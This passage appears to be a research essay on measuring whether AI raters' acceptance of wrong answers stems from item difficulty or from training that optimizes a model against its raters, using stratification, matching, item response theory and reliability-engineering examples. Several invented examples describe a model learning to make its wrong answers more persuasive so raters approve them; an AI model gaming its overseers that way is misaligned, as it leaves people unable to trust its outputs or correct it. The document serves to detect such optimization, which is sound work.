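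If *c* is the same on every item, difficulty adds nothing to the correlation, however much the model's error rate varies. The same is true if *c* varies but is uncorrelated with *s*. Most of the AI raters in the study by Zhou, Xu and colleagues may be close to this case, since harder problems did not consistently make them accept more wrong answers.

A researcher often knows roughly how *c* varies but not where the model's errors fall. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, solved a similar problem for a nuclear reactor with two protection systems. Engineers could estimate how often one system's hardware would fail in each of fewer than 20 types of emergency. For the software in the other system, they had only an overall failure rate. Bishop and colleagues found the worst case by a method they call "bin-filling".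 They assigned as many software failures as possible to the type of emergency in which the hardware was most likely to fail, then to the next most likely, until the failures added up to the overall rate.

The same procedure works for raters. Suppose they accept 10% of wrong answers on 70% of the items, 30% on another 20% of the items, and 70% on the last 10%. The average of *c* is 20%. If a model gets a quarter of all items wrong, its errors can't all be on the items that are hardest to check, and the highest possible false approval rate is 46%. If a better model gets only 8% wrong, all its errors could be on those items, and the rate could reach 70%. Unless researchers find out which items a very accurate model gets wrong, difficulty could explain any false approval rate up to the rate for the hardest items.

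### How difficulty can hide optimization

Negative covariances do occur in practice. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the model to people looking for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. They used data from 27 computer science students who had learned to check the code by reading it and 36 who had learned to test the programs. They measured how hard each fault was to find by each method as the share of students using that method who missed it.

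The covariance between code reading and testing was 0.004 in one program and −0.038 in the other. One fault in the second program escaped 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers, while another escaped 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. A reader and a tester together would miss 17.9% of that program's faults, whereas independence predicts 21.7%. Two readers together would miss 25.3%, more than the 19.4% that independence predicts, because readers tend to overlook the same faults. With only eight faults per program, a different selection could easily have changed the covariances.

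The covariance between the model's error rate and the rate at which raters accept wrong answers can also be negative. Suppose half the items on a test are anagrams and half are short factual essays. The model gets 60% of the anagrams wrong, and raters accept 5% of those wrong answers. It gets 20% of the essays wrong, and raters accept half of those. The average of *c* is 27.5%, but the false approval rate is only 16%, because most errors are on anagrams.

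Now suppose training on approval teaches the model to write more persuasive essays. It gets 25% of them wrong, and raters accept 70% of the wrong ones. The overall false approval rate rises to 24%, which is still below the original average of *c*, and 71% of the errors are on anagrams, which are easier to check. Anyone who looks only for a cluster of errors where checking is weak may therefore wrongly conclude that the training did no harm.

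Even a fall in the false approval rate doesn't rule out optimization. In the earlier example with easy and hard items, suppose training lowers the model's error rate to 20% on both kinds but also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Raters now accept 25% of the errors on easy items, up from 20%, and 65% of those on hard items, up from 60%. The overall false approval rate still falls, from 46.7% to 45%, because hard items now account for a smaller share of the errors, which outweighs the rise in the rate for each kind.

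### Computer aids for reading mammograms

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the same mathematics to breast cancer screening. A computer aid marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a human reader decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. The paper considers only patients who had cancer, so the machine fails if it doesn't mark the features that indicate cancer, and the reader fails if they don't recall the patient.

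If the reader and the machine search the X-ray separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance between their failures. A machine that finds the cancers readers tend to miss could therefore be very useful, even if it does much worse on other cancers.

But Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would ignore the marks during their own search. Readers might also judge a feature differently because the machine had marked it, or become complacent and rely on the marks. The researchers therefore used a second model, in which the reader's failure rate depends on whether the machine has succeeded. They illustrated it with invented figures of a realistic size:

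| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in a trial | 80% | 20% |
| Machine fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the machine fails | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses it when the machine succeeds | 14% | 40% |

Pooling all the cancers in this trial would show that readers missed 61% of those the machine had failed to mark and 18% of those it had marked. That difference of 43 percentage points overstates the marks' average effect. The difference is 4 points among easy cancers and 50 among difficult ones, which averages 13 across the trial's cases. The other 30 points come from difficulty, because most of the cancers the machine fails to mark are difficult, and readers often miss those anyway.

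Even the 50-point difference for difficult cancers may not reflect any influence of the marks. Strigini and colleagues warn that a group may mix easier cases, where both reader and machine tend to succeed, with harder ones, where both tend to fail. Suppose that the marks have no effect on readers, and that 41% of the difficult cancers are so faint that the machine never marks them and readers miss 90% of them. The machine always marks the rest, and readers miss 40% of those. The figures would exactly match the table.

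The mix of cases also affects comparisons between studies. If 90% of the cancers were easy instead of 80%, and nothing else changed, the share of cancers readers missed would fall from 23.5% to 18.9%. Two studies of the same model and raters could report different false approval rates just because one used harder items.

### What breaks the independence assumption

If researchers measure *c* on a model's own errors, the formula for the false approval rate is true by definition. They have to assume independence when they measure *c* on one set of wrong answers, such as those from before training, and use it to predict how often raters will accept another set. The prediction works only if raters are about equally likely to accept different wrong answers to the same item, or if the model keeps making the same mix of mistakes.

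This can fail without any optimization against raters. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that AI raters catch fewer of a stronger model's errors even on the same problems. A shared misconception can have a similar effect. Four of Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds numbers. A rater with the same belief would approve that mistake but might catch a different one in the same program.

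Broad groups of items can also make model and rater errors look dependent. If *x* stands for a whole group, such as all hard problems, some items in it will be harder than others for both the model and the rater. Littlewood and colleagues show in their 2001 review that the total covariance is the covariance between the groups' averages plus the average covariance within groups. Dividing items into groups removes only the first part.

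The railway experiment shows that the same grouping of faults can be fine enough for one pair of checkers and too coarse for another. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues sorted the 16 faults from both programs into two types. For one code reader and one tester, the two types accounted for almost all of the covariance. For two code readers, the averages for each type gave a 20.7% chance that both would miss a fault, while the data for individual faults gave 24.4%.

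Optimization against raters breaks the assumption more directly, by changing which mistakes the model makes on a given item. Knight and Leveson considered a similar process as one explanation for the faults their programs shared. Programmers may make many different mistakes, but compilers and tests catch the unusual ones, leaving common misconceptions that are harder to detect. Training on approval can filter a model's errors in much the same way, with raters in place of the tests.

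The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. For a single item, let *a* be the chance that raters accept a particular kind of wrong answer. Before training, *c* is the average of *a* over the model's wrong answers to that item. If one round of training makes the model produce each kind of answer in proportion to how often raters approved it, the new value is

*c*′ = E[*a*²]/E[*a*] = *c* + Var(*a*)/*c*.

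In the earlier example of 100 programs for one problem, *a* was 5% for half of the wrong programs and 85% for the other half. So *c* was 0.45, the variance was 0.16, and *c*′ was 0.81, the same as the rate after training. The variance term has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's, but it comes from differences between mistakes on one item, so differences in difficulty between items can't produce it.

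A rise in *c* on the same item is therefore better evidence of optimization than a rise in the overall false approval rate. But it isn't proof, because greater capability can also raise *c*.

Optimizing for raters' approval can also increase the covariance. This training discourages errors less on items where raters accept many wrong answers, so the model's error rate may stay high on those items. A covariance calculated from the trained model's error rates may therefore include some of the effect of optimization and make difficulty look more important than it is. Estimating the effect of difficulty alone requires error rates from a model that was never trained on those raters' approval.

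## How can the difficulty of an item be measured?

To find the share of a cluster that difficulty explains, a researcher needs a difficulty score for each item. The ideal score would be the probability that the model would have got the item wrong without training on raters' approval. Researchers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate difficulty from how people or other models do on the item, or from what the item seems to demand.

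### How people do on the item

One common measure of difficulty is the time a skilled person needs to complete the item. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, used this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR (2026) later listed several weaknesses of these times. The times come only from successful attempts, so a task that half the people fail can look no harder than one that everybody finishes. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, because nobody timed a person doing them.

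The time a person needs for an item depends on the amount of work as well as the chance of a mistake. Copying out a long list takes hours but isn't difficult. METR mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success on a set of paid programming jobs and the jobs' prices, which should roughly track the hours of work. An hour of human work can also differ in difficulty for a model from one field to another. The tasks that models can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software. Times are therefore most reliable for comparing items of the same kind.

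The share of people who get an item wrong is a more direct measure. Exam boards collect it by trying out questions on students. More than 300 medical students answered each question in one set of American medical licensing questions, enough to estimate a failure rate to within about six percentage points. Few benchmarks have such data, and the rate applies only to people with similar training.

Expert ratings cost less. The MATH benchmark, for example, labels each problem with a level from 1 to 5. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compares these levels with difficulty scores calculated from models' answers to 500 of the problems. The median score generally rises with the level, but the scores spread out at higher levels, and some levels are out of order in geometry and intermediate algebra. It is also unclear whether an expert rates a problem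 as hard because few people can solve it or because a wrong solution is easy to mistake for a right one.

### How other models do on the item

A reference model's failure rate is closer to the ideal score, because models tend to share strengths and weaknesses that people don't have. The researcher runs the reference model on each item several times and counts the failures. A few attempts give only a rough estimate. An item that the model gets wrong 5% of the time will show no failures in eight attempts about two times in three. A single model may also fail on items that most other models get right, which is a reason to average over several models.

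But the average depends on which models tried the item. If strong models fail one item half the time and weak models fail another half the time, the first is harder, although both have a failure rate of 50%. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, therefore use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of those answering them together. The two-parameter version gives the chance of a correct answer as

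P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the ability of the person or model, *b* is the difficulty of the item and *a* is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Discrimination is how sharply that chance rises with ability:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer if *a* = 0.5 | Chance of a correct answer if *a* = 2 |
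|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |

Two items with the same *b* can therefore be unequally hard for a particular model. Anyone who groups items by *b* should check that the items have similar discrimination, or group them instead by the predicted chance of failure for a model of the relevant ability. When discrimination is very low, meaning that strong models do no better on an item than weak ones, the item's official answer may be wrong. *AUDITA* (2026), which applies the formula to people and models answering questions about audio clips, notes that researchers also use the method to find problematic questions.

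To estimate model ability and item difficulty, a researcher records which models got which items right, and a program searches for the values that best fit the results. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted results. Estimates from two separate calculations are therefore comparable only if some items or models appear in both.

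The method can still work when some results are missing. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had results for only 51% of the possible pairs of model and task. When they discarded half of those results at random, the new difficulty scores ranked the tasks almost as before, with a correlation of 0.97.

Many researchers use a simpler version that gives every item the same discrimination. Sun and colleagues found that the extra parameter did not improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity on 21 of 25 benchmarks, and that the two-parameter estimates were unstable on the other four. If every model attempts every item equally often and guessing plays no part, the simpler version ranks items exactly as their raw failure rates do. It improves on raw failure rates when different models have tried different items.

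Difficulty scores depend on which models are used to estimate them. For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used 12 models of widely varying ability, and leaving out any one of them gave scores that still correlated with the originals at 0.9 or higher. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, reports that scores from 11 models of a single family, Qwen, correlated poorly with both models' measured accuracy and human ratings of difficulty. The two pools were almost the same size, so the lack of variety among the Qwen models probably contributed to the poor correlations.

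Results from a pool of models reveal little about the difficulty of items that all the models fail or all of them solve. An item that no model solves may be slightly too hard or impossible, and Liu and colleagues excluded such tasks from their analysis of a cybersecurity benchmark. As models improve, there are more items that every model solves.

Even a good difficulty score is of little use at levels of difficulty where there are no items to compare. Sun and colleagues looked for gaps in the distribution of item difficulty in 25 benchmarks. In 8 of them, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the range from the easiest item to the hardest. In two sets of 30 competition problems, the five largest gaps together covered about half the range.

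### Asking a language model, or scoring what the item demands

A quicker method is to show an item to a language model and ask how hard it is. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) tested this with 21 models or model settings on questions from four exams, whose difficulty was known from real students' results. The prompts included the correct answers. The correlation between the models' ratings and the students' results averaged only 0.28. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so averaging them won't remove the error they share.

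The ratings hardly predicted the models' own mistakes either. On average, a model rated a question it had answered wrongly as harder than one it had answered correctly 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adjusting for such a rating would leave most of the effect of difficulty in place.

In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) had GPT-4o label 1,825 programming problems Easy, Medium or Hard after removing the numerical limits from the descriptions. GPT-4o chose the right label for only 38% of the problems and called 83% of the Hard ones Easy. The missing limits often determine the difficulty, because a simple program may handle a list of a hundred numbers but be far too slow for a million. A conventional classifier scored 86%, but it was given the limits and each problem's acceptance rate, the share of submissions that succeed. The experiment is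 therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would do with the full problem.

Newer models may be more useful for ranking. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes an expert would need for various tasks. On the cybersecurity tasks, the models overestimated the times but got the order broadly right, which is enough to sort items into difficulty bands. On a set of software repairs, their estimates were too close together to separate the longer jobs.

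Rubrics rate different aspects of an item's difficulty separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines scales for an item's demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or specialist knowledge. Other scales cover how long the item takes, how unusual it is and how hard it is to guess the answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the resulting collection, in which a language model rated 16,108 items on 18 demands, each from 0 to above 5.

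*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) contrasts rubric scores with item response theory, which infers difficulty from responses. A rubric uses fixed descriptions of each level, so the score stays the same however models perform, which helps when training might have changed the model's performance. However, the 18 scores don't give a single measure of difficulty. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which uses a similar rubric, does not treat a level 4 demand on memory as equivalent to a level 4 demand on understanding other people. A researcher still needs results from people or reference models to convert the scores into a chance of failure.

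### How far do the measures agree?

In some comparisons, difficulty for people closely matches difficulty for models. For METR's tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the logarithm of human completion time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty scores based on models' results. But the longest of these tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any measure can separate a task of a few seconds from one of several hours. On the cybersecurity benchmark, the logarithm of completion time explained 45% of the variation.

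Agreement is much weaker within ordinary benchmarks. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, calculated difficulty scores for six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 models on each. They compared the scores with measures such as school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and answer length. Most correlations were weak and some were negative; the highest was 0.56, for answer length on MATH. Many of these measures describe the text of a problem, though, and a problem with a long answer isn't necessarily one that people get wrong.

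The exam data used by Li and colleagues are a better test, because they record real students' results. The correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.13 on the medical questions and 0.39 on the mathematics questions, with the two language exams in between. Among the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70% were answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. We can learn little about what is hard for models from questions that nearly all of them answer correctly, so the correlation might have been higher with harder questions.

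Other models' results are probably the better measure of difficulty for predicting a model's errors. Kordi and colleagues sorted the items in each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty score, then tested a newer family of models whose results had not been used to calculate the scores. The newer models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, reached a conclusion more favourable to human measures. For each of 60 models, they fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a problem's difficulty score from the numbers the model computes internally while reading the problem. For problems from the AMC mathematics competitions, whose scores came from human results, the best probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.88. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose scores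 came from models' results, the best correlation was 0.58.

Lugoloobi and Russell then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They fitted new probes at each step as the model's accuracy on a test set rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probes for human difficulty stayed about as accurate or improved, while those for model-derived difficulty got worse in many of the model's layers, by up to half. They conclude that human labels are a stable signal, but that labels derived from models' performance become misaligned as models improve.

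Training changed how well the model's internal numbers predicted the difficulty labels, not the labels themselves, so the result is weak evidence about which labels are better for comparing error rates. The two kinds of label also came from different sets of problems. School problems may vary less in difficulty than competition problems, which would make them harder to rank. The experiment tracked the probes in only one small model, which was rewarded for correctness rather than human approval. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with difficulty scores from older models, which may not reflect which problems are hard for a newly trained model.

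### When training has already changed the score

Measuring difficulty by the errors of the model under test can hide the effect the researcher is looking for. This is often the most convenient measure, because the researcher already has those errors.

Suppose 200 programming problems are equally hard to solve. Half come with a full set of tests, while the other half leave raters to write their own. A reference model gets 30% of each half wrong. Training on approval makes the model better only where raters can check its work well:

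| | Well-checked problems | Badly checked problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's error rate | 30% | 30% |
| Trained model's error rate | 10% | 30% |
| Difficulty band, scored from the reference model | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty band, scored from the trained model | Easy | Medium |

Scores from the reference model put all 200 problems in the same band, where the gap of 20 percentage points is visible. But if the scores come from the trained model, the two halves fall in different bands. No band then contains both kinds of problem to compare, and difficulty seems to explain the whole gap. Narrower bands make this worse, because the closer the trained model's error rates are within a band, the smaller the gap that can appear there.

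Leaving the tested model out of a pool may not be enough. If the other models learned from similar raters, they may have the same pattern of errors, and their average will make items that raters check badly look hard. This could affect existing scores, because the 12 models that Sun and colleagues used for most benchmarks had all gone through instruction tuning or similar training, which often includes human preferences. The scores changed little when any one model was left out, but that test can't reveal a bias that most of the pool shares.

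The remedy is to set the difficulty scores beforehand, using people or models that were never trained on the raters' approval. New items can be added to the same scale later. Sun and colleagues do this by having their original models attempt each new item, then calculating its difficulty with the models' estimated abilities held fixed.

A researcher can then keep the difficulties fixed, estimate the trained model's ability from well-checked items alone, and use the formula to predict how often that model should fail on the badly checked ones. Suppose the badly checked problems in the example were harder, so that the reference model got 50% of them wrong. With equal discrimination, the trained model's improvement on the well-checked problems implies an error rate of about 21% on the badly checked ones. If it actually gets 30% wrong, difficulty as measured by the reference model's errors doesn't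 account for the other 9 points. The prediction assumes that a general gain in ability would help equally on both kinds of problem.

Each source of fixed scores has drawbacks. People's results aren't affected by a model's training, but people and models often find different items hard. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, may fail because it doesn't follow the instructions. A model trained on automatic tests follows them better, but it may have learned less where the tests were poor. Its errors would then make poorly tested items look harder than they are, which could hide the effect of weak feedback on the model being studied. If two of these sources lead to the same conclusion, the choice of score matters less.

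### Why checking difficulty needs a separate score

None of these scores measures how often raters miss errors. A single score for the difficulty of both solving and checking would group a hard factoring problem with a hard theorem, although only the factoring problem has an answer that is easy to check.

A researcher can measure how hard an item is to check by giving raters a fixed set of wrong outputs for it and recording how many they accept. The outputs should date from before the training, because training may affect how persuasive they are. The result also depends on the raters, since an item will look hard to check if it happens to go to lenient ones.

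Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, handle such differences with an extension of item response theory. In their model, the chance that an output gets a particular score and not the next one down depends on four terms:

ln(*P*ₖ/*P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ.

Here *θ* is the quality of the output, *δ* is how demanding the criterion is, *ρ* is the severity of the rater and *τ*ₖ is how reluctant that rater is to move up to score *k*. The model was applied to ratings from 15 people, who had scored news summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe. The method works only if the raters' assignments overlap, because when one group of raters sees only one set of outputs, low scores could mean severe raters or poor outputs.

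A severe rater may reject good and bad outputs alike, so severity doesn't measure skill at finding errors. A model of how hard an item is to check would use only outputs known to be wrong, with one term for the rater's leniency and another for how easy it is to miss errors on that item.

The resulting score shows where checking is weak. When researchers hold solving difficulty fixed, they shouldn't also hold this score fixed, because that would remove the differences in verifiability whose effect they want to study.

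Adjusting for other scores can remove part of those differences in ways that are harder to notice. When experts call a problem hard because its wrong solutions look convincing, adjusting for their rating also adjusts for some of the difference in verifiability. Adjusting for human solving time may do the same, since people usually check their work before they finish. A reference model's failure rate is less prone to this problem because it doesn't depend on a rater's judgment. The rate may still be higher on items without tests, where the model can't check its own programs. The researcher should adjust for that increase, because it would exist without any training on approval.

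## What do stratifying and matching by difficulty show?

A researcher who has a difficulty score for every item, and a separate measure of how often raters miss errors on it, can compare items of similar difficulty. The simplest way is stratification: sort the items into bands of difficulty, then compare well-checked and badly checked items only within each band. This invented set of 2,000 items shows how much the result can change:

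| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 80 wrong out of 800 (10%) | 20 wrong out of 200 (10%) |
| Hard items | 100 wrong out of 200 (50%) | 400 wrong out of 800 (50%) |
| All items | 180 wrong out of 1,000 (18%) | 420 wrong out of 1,000 (42%) |

Within each difficulty band, the model's error rate is the same for hard-to-check and easy-to-check items. In the bottom row, the model is wrong more than twice as often on hard-to-check items, but only because 80% of them are also hard to solve, compared with 20% of the easy-to-check ones. Without the split by difficulty, this gap could look like evidence of optimization against raters.

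Epidemiologists often report such comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an error are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of correct ones, so they are 420/580 for the hard-to-check items and 180/820 for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.3. Within each of the two bands, the odds ratio is 1, which means there is no association.

*Dealing with confounding in the analysis*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, gives a similar invented example. Smoking seems to protect women against ovarian cancer, with an odds ratio of 0.46. But smokers were more likely than non-smokers to have used oral contraceptives, and women with cancer were less likely to have used them than women without it. The odds ratio is 0.90 among women who had used them and 0.98 among those who had not.

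Even if error rates in a sample are equal, verifiability could still have a modest effect in either direction. With 2,000 items divided as in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio within bands runs from about 0.8 to 1.3.

### Combining the bands

Now suppose the model gets more of the hard-to-check items wrong, 30 instead of 20 in the easy band and 480 instead of 400 in the hard band. Its overall error rate on hard-to-check items rises to 51%, and the pooled odds ratio rises to 4.7. This time a difference remains within the bands. In the easy band, the model gets 15% of the hard-to-check items wrong, compared with 10% of the others. In the hard band, it gets 60% of the hard-to-check items wrong, compared with 50% of the others.

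The odds ratios in the two bands are 1.6 and 1.5. Mantel and Haenszel (1959), in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, gave a formula that combines such figures into one. For each band *i*, let *a* be the number of wrong answers to hard-to-check items and *b* the number of wrong answers to easy-to-check ones. Let *c* and *d* be the corresponding numbers of correct answers, and *N* the number of items in the band. Then

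odds ratio = Σ(*a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ) / Σ(*b*ᵢ*c*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ).

Here the numerator is 30 × 720/1,000 + 480 × 100/1,000 = 69.6, and the denominator is 80 × 170/1,000 + 100 × 320/1,000 = 45.6. Their ratio is 1.5, with a confidence interval from about 1.2 to 2.0. So difficulty explains most but not all of the pooled association.

The formula averages the odds ratios in the bands, weighting each by *bc*/*N*. Larger bands and bands with a good mix of both kinds of item therefore get more weight. A band that has only one kind adds nothing to either sum.

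Averaging the error rates before computing the odds ratio would give a different answer. Mantel and Haenszel illustrate this with two groups of equal size. The rates to compare are 1% and 5% in one group and 95% and 99% in the other. The odds ratio is about 5 in both groups, but the averaged rates are 48% and 52%, which give an odds ratio of only 1.2. Averaged error rates are still useful for describing the size of an effect in percentage points. If each band counts equally, the average error rate is 37.5% on hard-to-check items and 30% on the others, which leaves about 7.5 points of the pooled 33-point gap.

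Adjustment can also make an association stronger. Mantel and Haenszel compared women who smoked more than a pack of cigarettes a day with women who had never smoked. For two types of lung cancer, the relative risk was 7.1 in the pooled data and 10.7 when they applied the formula to groups of similar age and occupation. Similarly, a real effect of verifiability would look too small in pooled data if the hard-to-check items were easier to solve.

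### Matching items one to one

Stratifying treats all the items in a band as equally hard. If the difficulty scores are fine-grained enough, a researcher can instead pair each hard-to-check item with an easy-to-check one that has nearly the same score. Mantel and Haenszel treat each pair as a band of two items, which simplifies their formula for the odds ratio. Pairs in which the model gets both items right or both wrong drop out, and the ratio is the number of pairs in which only the hard-to-check item is wrong divided by the number in which only the easy-to-check item is wrong.

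Suppose a researcher draws 200 pairs at random from each band of the second example. Across the 400 pairs, the hard-to-check item alone will be wrong in 87 on average, and the easy-to-check item alone in 57, so the odds ratio is again 1.5. But the pairs use only 800 of the 2,000 items, because one kind of item outnumbers the other by four to one in each band, which leaves 600 items in each band without a partner.

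Items can differ in subject, length and format as well as difficulty, and exact matches become scarce as the number of features grows. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) mentions a 1947 study with groups of 671 and 523 people, in which only 23 pairs matched exactly on six characteristics. Researchers now often match on a propensity score, which here would be the estimated chance that an item is hard to check, given its measured features. Two items with the same score may differ in some of those features, but the differences tend to cancel out across many pairs.

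Matching assumes that the paired items don't differ systematically in anything else that affects the model's errors. Leaving out an important cause of errors can therefore seriously bias the comparison, so Stuart recommends erring toward including more features. She also recommends choosing the matches without looking at the outcome, here the model's errors. Otherwise a researcher could try several sets of matches and keep the one with the most striking result.

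Some features are better left out, however. Suppose one benchmark happens to have more tests than another, and the problems are otherwise alike. The source of a problem then affects how well raters can check it but is unrelated to how hard it is. Comparing problems only within the same benchmark would remove these harmless differences in verifiability, so a larger share of the remaining differences would be tied to difficulty. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, warn that adjusting for such a variable can amplify the bias from unmeasured confounders.

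### Regression with terms for items and raters

Regression uses all the items and predicts the chance of an error from verifiability and difficulty together. If *p* is the chance that the model gets an item wrong, a common form is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *βh* + *γd* + *u*.

Here *h* is 1 for a hard-to-check item and 0 for any other, *d* is the difficulty score, and *u* is a separate term for each item. The adjusted odds ratio is e^*β*. The formula assumes that this ratio is the same at every level of difficulty and each extra point of difficulty changes the log odds of an error by the same amount. Stratification needs neither assumption within its bands, although a single Mantel–Haenszel figure is easiest to interpret when the bands have similar odds ratios.

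The item term matters when the model attempts each item several times. Ten attempts at one problem provide less information than single attempts at ten problems, because whatever makes the one problem unusual affects every attempt at it. A regression without *u* would treat the attempts as independent and understate the uncertainty.

If each item's term can take any value, the item terms absorb verifiability along with everything that makes one item harder than another. An item that is hard for a given group of raters to check is hard to check in every attempt, so nothing is left from which to estimate *β*. Researchers usually avoid this by treating the item terms as random draws unrelated to *h*. This assumes that the difficulty score has captured every relevant difference between well-checked and badly checked items, which is the point in dispute. Free item terms are useful mainly when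 two models attempt the same items.

When the outcome is a rater's verdict on a wrong output, the regression also needs a term for the rater, because some raters approve more readily than others. A single term assumes that a lenient rater is equally lenient on all outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed ratings of summaries and found that estimates of a rater's severity varied with the system that wrote the summaries, although many of the estimates came from small samples. They also tried to add a term for the system to the same statistical model, but could not separate its effect from the others with the data they had.

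### Why some hard items have to be easy to check

All of these methods need overlap, meaning that each level of difficulty has both well-checked and badly checked items. *Statistical matching for conservation science* gives an example of missing overlap. If intact habitat survives only on mountain tops, and every mountain top is protected, nobody can tell whether the protection or the location saved it. Similarly, if every hard item is hard to check and every easy item is easy to check, no comparison can separate the effects of difficulty and verifiability.

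Regression will still produce an estimate in this situation, by extending a pattern into a range where it has no data. Suppose a model gets 5%, 10%, 30% and 70% of items wrong at four increasing levels of difficulty, regardless of how well raters can check them. All the easy-to-check items are at the two lowest levels and all the hard-to-check ones are at the two highest. A straight line through the first two error rates predicts 15% and 20% for the other two levels. The model therefore seems to make 15 and 50 percentage points more errors at those levels than difficulty can explain, although verifiability has no effect. Stuart notes that the standard checks on a regression don't reveal a lack of overlap, but searching for matches does.

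Partial overlap can also leave a band with very little information for comparing the two groups. Mantel and Haenszel measure this information as *n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. They apply the formula to patients with and without a disease, but it works for items too. The hard band in the example has 200 easy-to-check and 800 hard-to-check items, which gives 160. If only 20 of the 1,000 items were easy to check, the result would be about 20, and with none it would be zero.

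Ordinary benchmarks may well have this problem, since difficult tasks are often hard to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models' accuracy in solving tasks correlated strongly with their accuracy in checking them, although Sudoku and the logic puzzle 3SAT were easier to check than expected from their difficulty. Researchers can address the problem by deliberately looking for the missing items. In the example, adding 1,000 hard items with the same mix would double the hard band's score to 320. Adding just 600 hard items that are easy to check would instead raise it to 400. For studies of diseases of old age, Mantel and Haenszel similarly advise choosing healthy people of the same ages as the patients, because a sample of healthy people from the general population will contain too few old ones.

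Researchers can also create such items. Sun and colleagues had a program rewrite existing benchmark questions to fill gaps in difficulty, and three new items per benchmark reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. A researcher could do something similar for verifiability by writing a full set of tests for half of the hard programming problems. Comparing the two halves is better than comparing hard Sudokus with hard proofs, because a model may be good at one kind of task for reasons unrelated to raters. If the aim is to study training, the raters must have those tests during training. Choosing at random which problems get tests would also remove the link between verifiability and difficulty, except for chance differences.

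*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations that are missing from a sample by chance from those that are impossible. Better sampling can supply the first kind but not the second. For example, there may be no quick way to check any long-range forecast, whether it is easy or hard to make. A researcher can drop such items and study those that overlap, but the result then applies only to tasks of that kind.

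### What noisy difficulty scores do

Suppose overlap is good but 20% of the difficulty labels in the first table are wrong, at random. Verifiability still has no effect, yet the bands now look like this:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Items labelled easy | 84 wrong out of 680 (12%) | 96 wrong out of 320 (30%) |
| Items labelled hard | 96 wrong out of 320 (30%) | 324 wrong out of 680 (48%) |

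The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is about 2.4, although the true value is 1. Half of the 320 hard-to-check items labelled easy are really hard, compared with 6% of the easy-to-check items labelled easy. The false gap is about 18 percentage points within each band, down from 24 in the pooled data, so stratifying by labels that are 80% accurate removes only about a quarter of it. Even if only 6% of the labels were wrong, the odds ratio would be 1.5, the same as the real effect in the second example.

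More data would only make the researcher more certain of the wrong answer. The confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 3.0 with these 2,000 items, and it would run from about 2.3 to 2.6 with 20,000.

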